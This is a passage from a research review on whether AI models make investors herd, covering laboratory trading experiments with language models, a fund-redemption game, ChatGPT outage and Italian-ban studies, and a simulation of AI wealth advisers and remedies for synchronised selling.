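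This rule also explains why the models followed their signals much more often when the price was sluggish. A trader who always values the share at 70 or 30 follows her signal as long as the price is between those two numbers. The sluggish price stays in that range until purchases outnumber sales by six. The responsive price reaches 70 after a single purchase, and a white signal then gives her no reason to trade. After two purchases, she sells whatever her signal is. The models' written explanations fit this account, except for Llama 3's, which rarely included the calculation.

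So the models avoided following the crowd largely because they ignored the information in its trades. In the experiments on random series, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o also seemed to apply one rule regardless of the circumstances, but the result there was overreaction rather than an apparent resistance to herding.

### Telling the models to make money

Instructions to maximise profit barely changed how often the models herded. Hansen and Lee told them to act as a professional trader, a robo-adviser or a perfectly rational agent, and with the sluggish price the models still herded in fewer than 0.5% of decisions. Raising the stakes to a million pounds per point had no more effect than these instructions.

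The models herded far more when the prompt told them, round by round, that following the herd was optimal and which way to trade. With this prompt and the sluggish price, they herded in 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75%, and Nova Pro never did. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0 points. A real trader could not write this prompt, because it requires knowing the true odds.

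The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Hansen and Lee's formula counts every past purchase as a sign of a white signal, but herding traders buy regardless of their signal, so their purchases give no information about it. Also, after two purchases the share is still worthless about one time in six, and a herd that forms in those cases will push the price the wrong way.

Hansen and Lee simulated this over 100 rounds, using the frequencies from the sluggish version. The table shows how far the final price was from the share's value across 1,000 runs:

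| Traders | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs without guidance | 0.19 | 4.57 |
| People | 0.37 | 78.24 |
| Half LLMs, half people | 0.19 | 34.53 |
| LLMs told when to herd | 0.04 | 99.99 |

The herding models usually gave the most accurate price, but in a few runs the price went to 100 for a worthless share, or to 0 for a valuable one. The models that followed their own signals avoided this because each signal added new information.

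### A fund that investors can leave

In a run on a fund, investors have a reason to leave early even if they have learned nothing from others' trades. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies this with a simple game. A fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must choose between redeeming for 1 now and staying. If nobody redeems, each share later pays $2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1.

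The fund has to sell investments quickly to pay those who leave, and it must sell 1.25 worth of them to raise 1. The remaining investors bear the loss. If $W$ investors redeem, each one who stays receives

$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

The table shows what staying pays, compared with 1 for redeeming:

| Other investors who redeem | Staying pays, if θ is 0.6 | Staying pays, if θ is 0.8 |
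|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

Each withdrawal makes staying less attractive for everyone else. At 0.6, an investor should stay if she expects fewer than 20 others to withdraw, and withdraw if she expects more. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone withdraws" are therefore stable outcomes, although everyone does better if all stay. Withdrawing is always better below 0.5, and staying is always better above about 0.77.

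### Two kinds of artificial investor

Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with two kinds of AI. The first was Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning algorithm starts without knowing the rules. For each level of $\theta$, it keeps one score for redeeming and one for staying, and after each choice it updates the score of the action it took:

$$\text{new score} = 0.9 \times \text{old score} + 0.1 \times \text{payoff}$$

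The algorithm usually picks the action with the higher score and sometimes picks at random, to learn what the other action pays. Each algorithm played 500,000 times, and the share of its choices made at random fell from almost all at the start to less than 1% at the end.

The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy read the rules and the payoff formula and decided once, without practice.

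Anand and colleagues also ran the game with default risk. With probability $\theta$, the fund pays those who stay as if $\theta$ were 1, and otherwise it pays them nothing. The average payoff is the same, so this change should not matter to an investor who cares only about averages. In a further version, investors did not know $\theta$ and each received a noisy private estimate of it.

| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
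|---|---|---|
| Known θ, no default risk | All redeem below 0.56, none above | All redeem below 0.5, none above 0.77, some in between |
| Known θ, default risk | Runs continue up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Private estimates, no default risk | More redeem than theory predicts when estimates are noisy | Close to theory, which puts the switch at about 0.57 |

The claim that language models redeem less than Q-learning investors therefore depends on default risk. Without default risk, some of the language models redeemed between 0.56 and 0.77, while none of the Q-learning investors did.

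### How trial and error leads to a run

Without default risk, the Q-learning investors switched between withdrawing and staying at exactly the point where staying becomes more profitable if every other investor is equally likely to do either. This may be because the other investors did choose at random early in training.

Default risk can lead the algorithms to redeem even when staying pays more on average, because they learn from individual payoffs. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and everyone stays. The fund pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, so the score for staying is around 1.6. Five defaults in a row would cut it to 0.94, below the score of 1 for redeeming. The chance of such a streak is about 1 in 3,000, but the algorithms play many thousands of times. Once an algorithm starts to redeem, it gets 1 every time and seldom tries staying again, so it does not learn that staying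 is better. Its redemption also lowers the payoff for the investors who stay.

Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The algorithms were still redeeming at levels up to about 0.85, where staying pays 1.70 on average if nobody leaves and 1.11 even if everyone else does.

The size of the effect depends on the design. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the same average payoff, the switching point fell by about 0.2. Algorithms that gave less weight to each new payoff took longer to switch to redeeming, and the slowest never switched during the simulation. When all the investors could redeem and the fund could run out of money, runs continued up to about 0.95, even though leaving early had also become risky.

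Researchers studying pricing algorithms have often found that Q-learning programs settle on high prices that benefit all of them. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, contrasts this with the redemption game, where the algorithms coordinate on an outcome that is bad for all of them.

### Why identical language models disagreed

The language models avoided the hot stove effect because they calculated the average payoff from the formula. They also correctly calculated how many withdrawals would make staying a bad choice. At 0.6 their answer was 20, as in the table above, and at 0.55 it averaged 13.6, against an exact figure of 13.3.

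Anand and colleagues used a language model to sort the copies' written reasoning at 0.55 and found that they disagreed about what the others would do. Some copies expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all, and stayed. Others expected everyone to play safe, assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, or prepared for the worst, and redeemed.

All the copies had the same prompt, and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. They attribute the differences to tiny numerical variations between runs, which can change which of two equally defensible arguments a model follows. Copies of a model usually make similar errors on questions with one right answer, but here theory allows more than one answer, and the copies chose different ones.

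The copies reasoned more alike when they received private estimates. All 30 now assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, which is the standard solution in economic theory. Some of the explanations named the type of game, so the model may have applied a textbook solution that it would not recognise in a real fund. The copies' choices also matched theory less closely in the one round that Anand and colleagues describe in detail, where $\theta$ was 0.55 and estimates were up to 0.05 too high or too low. In that round, 16 of the 30 redeemed, while the formula gives about 22 redemptions on average.

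The models also redeemed less when the researchers removed every reference to funds and investors from the prompt. The researchers suspect that financial language brings out a caution that models learn from human feedback. They compared both kinds of AI with theory, not with people, so the experiment cannot show whether a fund with human investors would be safer.

### A mistake that everyone starts with

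Neither experiment tests what happens if all the investors already share a mistaken belief. In the herding experiment, each signal has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, so among eight traders wrong signals outnumber right ones only about 6% of the time. If all eight relied on one model's reading of the news, they would have the same signal and would all be wrong together 30% of the time. With the responsive price, eight sales on a wrong signal would push a share worth 100 down to about 0.1, even though each trader would be following her own signal rather than herding.

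Hansen and Lee acknowledge that traders who use AI to interpret news may receive more similar signals. Their closest test of this was a version in which red meant good news and green meant bad news, the reverse of the usual convention. Claude 3.5 traded against its signal in every decision, so all its copies made the same mistake without copying one another. With the sluggish price, Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro still followed their signals every time, while Llama 3 herded in about 36% of decisions. Unlike the shared errors measured across different companies' models, Claude 3.5's mistake did not extend to the whole group.

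The errors in the private estimates in the redemption game are also independent, and they average out to zero. Suppose instead that $\theta$ is 0.8 and every investor believes it is 0.45. Redeeming then looks best to each of them whatever the others do, so better reasoning about the other investors would not prevent a run. All 30 investors who can leave do so, and they and the 20 who cannot leave each get 1.00 instead of the 1.60 they would have received if all 30 had stayed.

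In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) find in a theoretical model that common data is one of the features of AI that make crises faster and more severe. Anand and colleagues' game could test part of that idea if every investor received the same wrong estimate instead of separate noisy ones.

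## What trading data show about shared models

Researchers decide which model each trader uses in a laboratory market, but they seldom know who uses one in a real market, so they have to look for signs of model use in prices and trading records. The best-known precedent dates from August 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT, when hedge funds with similar statistical models lost money at the same time.

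### The hedge-fund losses of August 2007

These funds were market-neutral. Each bought the shares its models favoured and sold short an equal amount of the shares they disfavoured, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected it. On 7 and 8 August many of them lost heavily, although the overall market moved little. By mid-August, some of the most consistently profitable funds had reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month.

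Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. It lost money in the same week. They attribute the losses to one or more large funds selling their portfolios quickly, probably to raise cash after losses in another market, such as mortgage debt.

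Such a sale can spread to other funds. Suppose a second fund has $100 of its own money, owns $400 of shares and has shorted another $400, and a larger fund holds the same portfolio. When the larger fund sells its holdings and buys back its shorts, the shares both funds own fall by 2% and the shares both have shorted rise by 2%. The second fund loses $8 on each side and has $84 left. If its lenders limit each side to four times its own money, it must shrink each side to $336. It therefore sells $56 of the falling shares and buys back $72 of the rising ones, which moves prices further against everyone with the same portfolio.

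The second fund's forecasts could have been good. Khandani and Lo doubt that bad forecasts were the main problem in 2007, because much of the loss reversed on 10 August, whereas a real breakdown of the models would have lasted. Funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the rebound. Khandani and Lo argue that the worst losses hit the portfolios that overlapped most with the one that started the selling, and that those portfolios overlapped because managers had built them with similar methods. The strategy also became more fragile as more money went into it, because each trade earned less and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up.

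In a follow-up with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades. They found signs that the selling had begun in July, and that market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, began pulling back on 8 August. Both papers rely on simulated strategies instead of the funds' own records, and Khandani and Lo call the hypotheses in the 2008 paper speculative.

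A shared language model could start the same chain of events if it led many investors to hold the same shares with borrowed money. The evidence on AI is mostly about an earlier step, whether the model makes people trade alike.

### Trading while ChatGPT is down

An outage cuts off all ChatGPT users at once, for reasons unrelated to the stock market, such as a software bug or a power failure at a data centre. If trading changes during the outage, ChatGPT was probably influencing it.

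Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell, especially for companies with fresh news and those with many short-term institutional owners. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the research began, give different estimates of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports roughly 10% of average volume, and the other article roughly 6%. According to Chong, volume fell markedly only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT for research and not to place orders.

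*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies individual investors' trading during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, which covered about 35 hours of trading time. US brokers often fill these investors' orders off the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than a round price, which makes the trades recognisable in trading records. For 2,340 stocks, the paper compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the five previous trading days. During outages, individuals' trading volume was 5.6% lower and their number of trades was 6.3% lower.

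As a check, He ran the same test on the day before each outage and found no significant fall. But the estimates for those days were about half as large as those for the outage days, so part of the measured effect may come from quiet spells that began before the outages.

### Whether the trades became more alike

Trading volume can rise without trades becoming more similar, as it would if a thousand people each asked ChatGPT about a different share and traded on the answer.

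To measure similarity, He calculated how much of the variation across stocks a single common factor could explain, first for returns and then for individuals' order imbalances. A stock's order imbalance is purchases minus sales, divided by their sum, so 65 purchases and 35 sales give an imbalance of 30%.

| Variation explained by one common factor | ChatGPT available | During outages |
|---|---|---|
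| Returns, within industries | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| Returns, whole market | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Individuals' order imbalances, within industries | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Individuals' order imbalances, whole market | 3.2% | 3.0% (difference not significant) |

Share prices moved together noticeably more when ChatGPT was working. But returns reflect everybody's trading and all the day's news, so they are only indirect evidence of what ChatGPT's users did. Order imbalances are more direct evidence, but their common factor is small and changes reliably only within industries.

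Another of He's results counts against herding. If ChatGPT gave many people the same advice about a share, their orders should be more one-sided when ChatGPT is available. The average order imbalance, ignoring its direction, was about 29% and did not change significantly during outages. The imbalance varied roughly 1% more from one interval to the next without ChatGPT.

He also reports that investors disagreed more during outages, but he infers disagreement from unusual trading volume in a stock. The increases are only 5% to 10% of the measures' standard deviations. They are also hard to reconcile with the fall in individuals' trading over the same hours, since heavier trading counts as disagreement in these measures.

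Comparing people's trades with what an AI tool would conclude about a company gives more direct evidence. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), individuals' trades began to follow this "AI sentiment" almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the match fell away during outages. Short sellers had already followed the same signal for years, in data going back to 2010. Individuals may therefore have been catching up with professionals, so that two groups that used to rely on different information came to share some of it.

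### Whether prices got worse

Both outage studies found that when ChatGPT was down, prices fluctuated less and each trade moved the price less. In He's data, volatility fell by about 9% and the price impact of each trade by 15%. The two studies interpret these changes in opposite ways.

Price impact, the amount an order moves the price, falls when ChatGPT's users lose access to it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao interpret the fall as a sign that these users are well informed. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed people, so they protect themselves by moving their prices further after each order. Another interpretation, from He, is that the users overreact together when they have ChatGPT, and their orders push prices too far.

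Later prices can show whether investors traded on information or overreacted, because only the effect of an overreaction reverses. He found that when individual investors were net sellers of a share, its price fell over the next few minutes and recovered within three to five days. This reversal was weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that ChatGPT encouraged excessive selling, though the differences were mostly significant only at the 10% level.

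The results for buying are the opposite. In the figures He presented in June 2026, shares that individuals bought on balance while ChatGPT was available did not fall back afterwards. During outages, such purchases were followed by significantly lower returns over three days. By the same test, ChatGPT seems to have made individuals' selling worse and their buying better. He's paper discusses only the selling in detail.

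Two other studies suggest that ChatGPT helped prices reflect information. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading with its help made prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that prices took longer to absorb news during ChatGPT outages. It used variance ratios, which compare how much a price moves over long intervals with how much it moves over short ones. The ratios rose during outages, which means that prices were still drifting towards their new levels. The paper's theoretical model predicts that the benefit will grow as language models spread and later shrink as their users' errors become more correlated.

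One of He's findings connects with the trend-following that other researchers found in GPT-4o. Individual investors tend to trade against recent price moves, selling after a rise and buying after a fall, which makes it easier for others to trade. During ChatGPT outages, they traded against overnight moves more than five times as strongly. Perhaps ChatGPT discouraged them from betting against the trend, but He could not see users' questions or ChatGPT's answers.

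He also estimates that the part of volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5% during outages, which is surprisingly large given that outages removed about 6% of individuals' trades. Institutions use ChatGPT too, which could explain some of the drop. But with 21 outages, the estimate also depends heavily on whether the market was calm during those hours for other reasons.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

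Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. The ban gave researchers a longer test than any outage. It also gave them a comparison group, because foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies could still use ChatGPT.

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used text-detection software to confirm that analysts in Italy used less AI during the country's ChatGPT ban. These analysts issued fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts than foreign analysts did. If ChatGPT had mainly spread a shared error, removing it should have made the forecasts more accurate.

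Bid–ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which market makers buy and sell, widened in Italy, but a study by He found that they narrowed in the United States during outages. The length of the interruption may explain the difference. A month-long interruption prevents analysts from publishing some of their research, while a two-hour one reduces trading but has little effect on research.

An earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reports that Italian companies with more exposure to the technology lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed companies during the ban. This shows that investors expected the ban to hurt those companies' business, but it doesn't measure how well the market priced them.

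He also cites a study of trading accounts by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov, which found that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, with no change in risk-adjusted performance. ChatGPT may therefore have helped people diversify. But many people can each hold a well-diversified portfolio and still hold the same one, and it was the overlap between investors that mattered in 2007.

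### Whether machine investors have to agree

Models with the same data can reach different conclusions, although it is sometimes assumed that they won't. Bali, Kelly and colleagues (2023) show this in *Machine Forecast Disagreement*. They created artificial investors, each a machine-learning model with a slightly different specification, and gave them all the same data to forecast each stock's return. A stock's machine forecast disagreement is the spread of these forecasts.

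Disagreement among machine forecasts predicted stock returns in LeCompte's *Machine Stock Return Forecast Disagreement and Future Return*, which covers US stocks from July 1966 to December 2022. A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the least disagreement and shorted the tenth with the most earned 14% a year before trading costs.

Bali and colleagues attribute the returns to the cost of short selling, following a 1977 argument by the economist Edward Miller. Suppose five investors value a share at $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12, and the two most optimistic can buy all the shares available. The price will be about $11, because the pessimists find it too costly to bet against the share. If the valuations were $9.80, $9.90, $10, $10.10 and $10.20, the price would be about $10.10. More disagreement makes the share more overpriced, and its price falls later.

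The researchers built the variety in, so the result shows that machine investors can disagree, but it doesn't show that real ones do. Investors that disagree can also share a mistake, since their forecasts can differ and still all be too high.

In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave the same news headlines to six leading commercial language models and found that the models predicted substantially different returns. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the models reason about causes. As with the machine-learning investors, stocks on which the models disagreed more had lower returns later. For small companies, disagreement also strengthened the slow drift in prices after an earnings report, while for large ones it delayed the immediate reaction.

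### Which models place the orders

Even a varied set of models can produce uniform trading if only some of them trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested this in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, using simulated markets rather than trading records. Each market had 15 agents, five from each of the small open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers kept the agents the same and changed only the wording of a company announcement.

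When the text of a layoff announcement added an explanation to the facts, Mistral's agents traded at 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%. Their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the market went from a surplus of 54 sell orders to a surplus of 55 buy orders. In an announcement about issuing new shares, the wording again changed which models traded, but their responses cancelled out, so the surplus of sell orders barely changed (29 against 26).

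Li and Bandyopadhyay then preregistered a larger test with six new events. Adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from some models to others, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. The same models gained under both wordings in only three of the six events, so the results of one test could not be used to predict which model would dominate the next.

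Mixing models still reduced one-sided trading. After the original share-issue announcement, all orders were buys in the Mistral-only markets and sells in the Qwen-only markets, while only four of 30 mixed markets were entirely one-sided. The models are small, and the simulated assets had no true value, so the experiment can't show whether prices got better or worse. But it weakens the idea that a regulator could measure diversity by counting the models firms have installed.

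### Holdings and capital flows

The most direct test for a repeat of 2007 would be to check whether institutions that use AI have come to own the same shares. Large US investment managers report their shareholdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter on Form 13F. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) simulate institutional portfolios, tuning the simulation to resemble patterns in 99.5 million reported holdings, and find that the portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024. Because they built shared noise into AI users' signals, the rise is not independent evidence that AI made portfolios more alike.

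The theory behind it concerns how long a profitable pattern lasts once many AI systems trade on it:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}$$

Here $h$ is the half-life, the time until half the profit is gone, $\theta$ is the rate at which the pattern fades without AI, and $\delta$ is the extra fading from AI trading. With their value for $\theta$ of 0.012 a month, the half-life without AI is about 58 months. They estimate that it falls to about 18 months if 70% of institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar, so in this model AI more than triples the rate of fading.

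*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) reports that Meng and Chen (2026) test a related model on actual 13F holdings. These filings give an incomplete picture because they omit short positions, which made up half of each market-neutral portfolio in 2007.

Toledo and colleagues studied share purchases and sales by foreign investors in 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. After changes in US monetary policy, herding among algorithmic funds made money leave these markets faster, but only when global markets were already volatile. The evidence is weaker when they leave out the financial crisis of 2008–09. Most of the period also came before investors had language models, so the study is better evidence about older trading algorithms than about today's AI.

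He wrote in March 2026 that regulators had warned about AI-driven herding but that direct evidence had been lacking. None of these studies traces a particular crash or surge in 2025 or 2026 to similar AI models.

### What a price reveals when traders have strong models

A price can become less informative even if no model makes a systematic error. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares two investors. One visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, and the other uses AI to find a subtle pattern in published reports. Both may trade profitably and move the price, but only the first adds a fact that was not already public.

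The theory predicts that better AI makes investors trade less on private facts of this kind. In the simplest version, an investor's response to a private clue is

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma v}$$

where $\beta$ is how much the clue changes her forecast, $v$ is the risk that remains and $\gamma$ is her caution. Suppose her uncertainty about a company's sales has a variance of 4, and the clue has noise with a variance of 4. She gives the clue a weight of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Now an AI that reads public reports cuts her uncertainty to 1, and the weight drops to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

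Her remaining risk also falls, which encourages her to take larger positions. If luck adds a variance of 4 to the payoff, her total risk after the clue falls from 6 to 4.8. With a caution of 1, her response still falls from 0.5/6 = 0.083 to 0.2/4.8 = 0.042, so she trades half as much on what only she knows, even though she forecasts better.

Other investors can still learn something from the price, because it now carries some of the AI's analysis. How much they gain depends on what they could have worked out for themselves. Shimao calculated the change in the value of seeing the price as advanced AI spreads, in a theoretical market and in a simulated one where neural networks learn to forecast and trade:

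| Who is looking at the price | Theoretical market | Neural-network market |
|---|---|---|
| Investor with limited computing power | +36% | +12.4% |
| Investor with advanced AI | −13% | −6.8% |

Investors who never upgrade add to the loss of private information in prices. After retraining their old models on prices changed by the new AI, they too respond less to private clues. In the theoretical market, a measure of how clearly prices reflect new private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrived, and to 2.07 after everyone had retrained.

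The same process makes an upgrade less valuable, because a trader gains less from repeating analysis that competitors have already built into the price. In the neural-network market, the benefit of moving from the weak model to the strong one fell by 44% as adoption spread.

Shimao also looked for the pattern in real earnings data. Across 58,807 quarterly company results, adding the share price and other current market data reduced a simple model's mean squared error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. In a separate test with 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol moved its earnings forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did in response to the same private estimate. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that prices have changed because more traders use AI. Showing that would require comparing similar markets with more and less AI trading.

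Some investors still gain from having better AI than others. *Generative AI and Asset Management* compared funds before and after they adopted generative AI with funds that did not adopt it. Hedge funds that adopted it earned 2% to 4% more a year after allowing for risk, while other types of funds did not benefit. Shimao's model and Meng and Chen's both predict that this advantage will shrink as adoption spreads. In Shimao's, investors then have less reason to pay for further upgrades, while in Meng and Chen's they keep spending on AI just to keep up.

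## Synchronised selling and what central banks are doing about it

Investors who make similar forecasts may end up with similar holdings. That does little harm until something such as bad news or a sudden increase in price swings makes them all sell. If automatic rules do the selling, prices can fall before anyone has reconsidered the decision to sell, and the lower prices trigger more automatic selling. The losses then spread to investors who never used the forecasting models and to banks that lent to those who did.

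### How a first fall grows

Suppose that each 1% fall in prices triggers automatic selling that pushes prices down by a further $\kappa$%. A first fall of $\Delta p_0$ leads to a second of $\kappa\,\Delta p_0$, a third of $\kappa^2 \Delta p_0$, and so on, which adds up to

$$\text{total fall} = \frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}$$

An initial fall of 2% becomes 2.5% if $\kappa$ is 0.2 and 10% if it is 0.8. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more, the selling stops only when the sellers run out of shares or other investors step in. The value of $\kappa$ rises with the share of the market that follows such rules, how much the rules sell after a given fall, and how far each sale moves the price.

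Forecasts do not appear in this formula, and past episodes did not need shared forecasts. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), investors had $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance in October 1987, using formulas that called for selling as prices fell. A few institutions did much of the selling. In August 2007, overlapping portfolios spread the losses among hedge funds.

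A milder case happened in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and follow similar strategies. Market contacts told the Bank that French government bond yields rose partly because such funds were cutting their positions. The effects on other markets were limited.

### A simulated market of AI wealth advisers

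Kohli simulated a market to test whether AI wealth advisers could cause the same kind of selling. Each client has an agent that reads the news, forms a view, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and places the orders. The market contains shares in 20 large American companies. Their underlying returns are drawn in random blocks from 8,312 real trading days between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' orders then push prices away from that path.

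The agents are formulas, not language models. Kohli set some of the formulas' parameters from measurements and assumed others:

| Feature | Main setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the market that agents manage | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | Assumption |
| Clients using the largest AI provider | 80.5% | Worldwide chatbot use, September 2026 |
| Part of the models' views common to all providers | 48% | The variance floor that Ross and colleagues measured |
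| Part of each view specific to the client | 40% | Assumption |
| Agents that hold fewer shares when volatility rises | 50% | Practice of existing funds |
| Agents that halve their shares after a 15% loss | 30% | Rules like those of 1987 |

With these market shares, two clients chosen at random use the same provider 66% of the time, so the correlation between their views is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49. Even a very large number of clients is then equivalent to only about 1/0.49 = 2.0 independent investors. With countless tiny providers the figure would still be only 3.5, because the part common to all models would remain.

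Kohli measures danger by how far the agents themselves push down the share index over five days, and reports the fall that is exceeded in only the worst 1% of five-day periods. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Five-day returns in this market have a standard deviation of about 2.7%, so the agents add to bad weeks but do not dominate them.

The estimates are noisy. Two sets of runs with what seem to be the same main settings gave 1.41% and 1.95%, so small differences between scenarios mean little.

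Speed made the falls larger. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional robo-adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on dates staggered over the month. The 1-in-100 fall was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the agents, which checked risk daily and traded immediately.

The feedback loop, however, was weak. Kohli estimated $\kappa$ at no more than 0.06, enough to enlarge a first fall by only about 6%, even in a harsher version where every agent followed automatic rules and price impact grew in proportion to order size. In that version, the 1-in-100 fall still reached 10.5% when agents managed 20% of the market, mainly because so many of them sold in response to the same outside events.

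In one extra test, Kohli assumed that other traders withdrew sharply in a crisis, so that each order moved prices much further. A spiral followed, and one of the three simulated markets collapsed.

### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also replayed seven real episodes with the agents added. At a 10% share of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 pandemic crash by 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of about 40%. They deepened the falls in 1998 and 2011 by 2.5 and 1.8 points. In 2008, the final low was 1.5 points shallower because the agents sold early and were buying again before the bottom.

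The 2020 figure may be too high. Kohli estimates from earlier research that up to $2 trillion was already under some form of volatility management. Funds managed this way sell when volatility rises, so the real 2020 prices already reflect some of this selling, and the replay adds the agents' selling on top of it.

### Crowded shares and a falling index

Kohli found that the index was in no more danger when everyone used the same provider, even with only two independent opinions in the market. Moving from fully independent views to a single provider changed the 1-in-100 fall little and, if anything, reduced it.

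Most investment views are relative. An agent that likes one share buys it and sells another, so a million agents with the same view push one price up and the other down while the index barely moves. The index falls when agents sell shares for cash, and in this market the automatic rules cause most of those sales.

Kohli's explanation for the slight reduction relies on the square-root law, a common finding that an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. Take two shares, and let the price distortion be the square root of the net orders the market has not yet absorbed. If there are no such orders and everyone sells 4 units of each share, both prices fall by 2. Now suppose a popular view has already left 9 units of net buying in one share and 9 units of net selling in the other. Selling 4 units of each takes the first distortion from 3 to 2.2 and the second from −3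 to −3.6, an average fall of only about 0.7, so the existing crowding makes the index fall less. When Kohli made price impact proportional to order size instead, the reduction shrank, as expected under this explanation, though the difference was within the margins of error.

Kohli concludes that concentration on a few models leads to crowding, where many clients buy or sell the same shares together, but not to market-wide selling. The claim about crowding has weaker support, because the test behind it shows the effect of stronger trading rather than of fewer providers. The test made agents act more strongly on their views, which raised large five-day distortions in individual shares, relative to the index, from 3.3% to 4.5%.

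When Kohli replaced the providers' real market shares with ten equal ones, these distortions shrank by 1% in the main version, which is not clearly different from zero, and by 5% (±3) with stronger trading. Making advice more personal reduced them by 10% to 15%. So in this simulation, the common part of the models' views causes most of the crowding, and splitting the market among more companies does not remove it.

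### When the same false story reaches many agents

Misinformation is the exception, because a false story can make shares in general look bad. Agents that believe it move into cash, and the index falls. Kohli tested this with a five-day dose of false pessimism, which could come from a misread news report or a corrupted data source:

| Who receives the false story | Largest fall in the index |
|---|---|
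| Every provider, at today's market shares | 1.22% |
| Every provider, if there are ten equal ones | 1.28% |
| Only the largest consumer provider (80% of agents) | 1.05% |
| Only the largest business provider (40%) | 0.67% |
| Only one of ten equal providers (10%) | 0.19% |

Using a variety of models protects the market well if one company's model fails, but it gives no protection if the same false story misleads every model. The simulated traders in the experiment by Ross and colleagues were in this situation, since they all read the same false commentary. How often a false story would mislead all the leading models at once remains an open question, and Kohli's formulas can't be used to estimate it.

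### Why changing the selling worked better

Kohli tried several remedies, each in a market with the same underlying returns, clients and views as the version without it. The table gives the change in the 1-in-100 fall with its 95% margin:

| Remedy | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) |
| Random noise in each agent's views, largest dose | +12% (±4) |
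| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on agents' total trading on busy days | −35% (±4) |
| Varying the automatic rules between clients | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The remedies in the top half change what agents think, and those in the bottom half change when and how much they sell. Random noise did harm because agents kept trading on it, turning their portfolios over 11 times a year and costing clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. The three selling remedies together had no measurable cost to clients.

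A volatility target shows why varying the rules helped so much. In the simulation, a client who normally holds 60% in shares has a target of 12% a year for the volatility of the whole portfolio. If the volatility of shares rises to 25%, the portfolio's rises to 15%. To return to 12%, the agent cuts shares by a fifth, to 48% of the portfolio. A client who normally holds 90% has a target of 18%, so the agent cuts that client's shares by a fifth too. All these clients start selling at about the same point, when the volatility of shares passes 20%.

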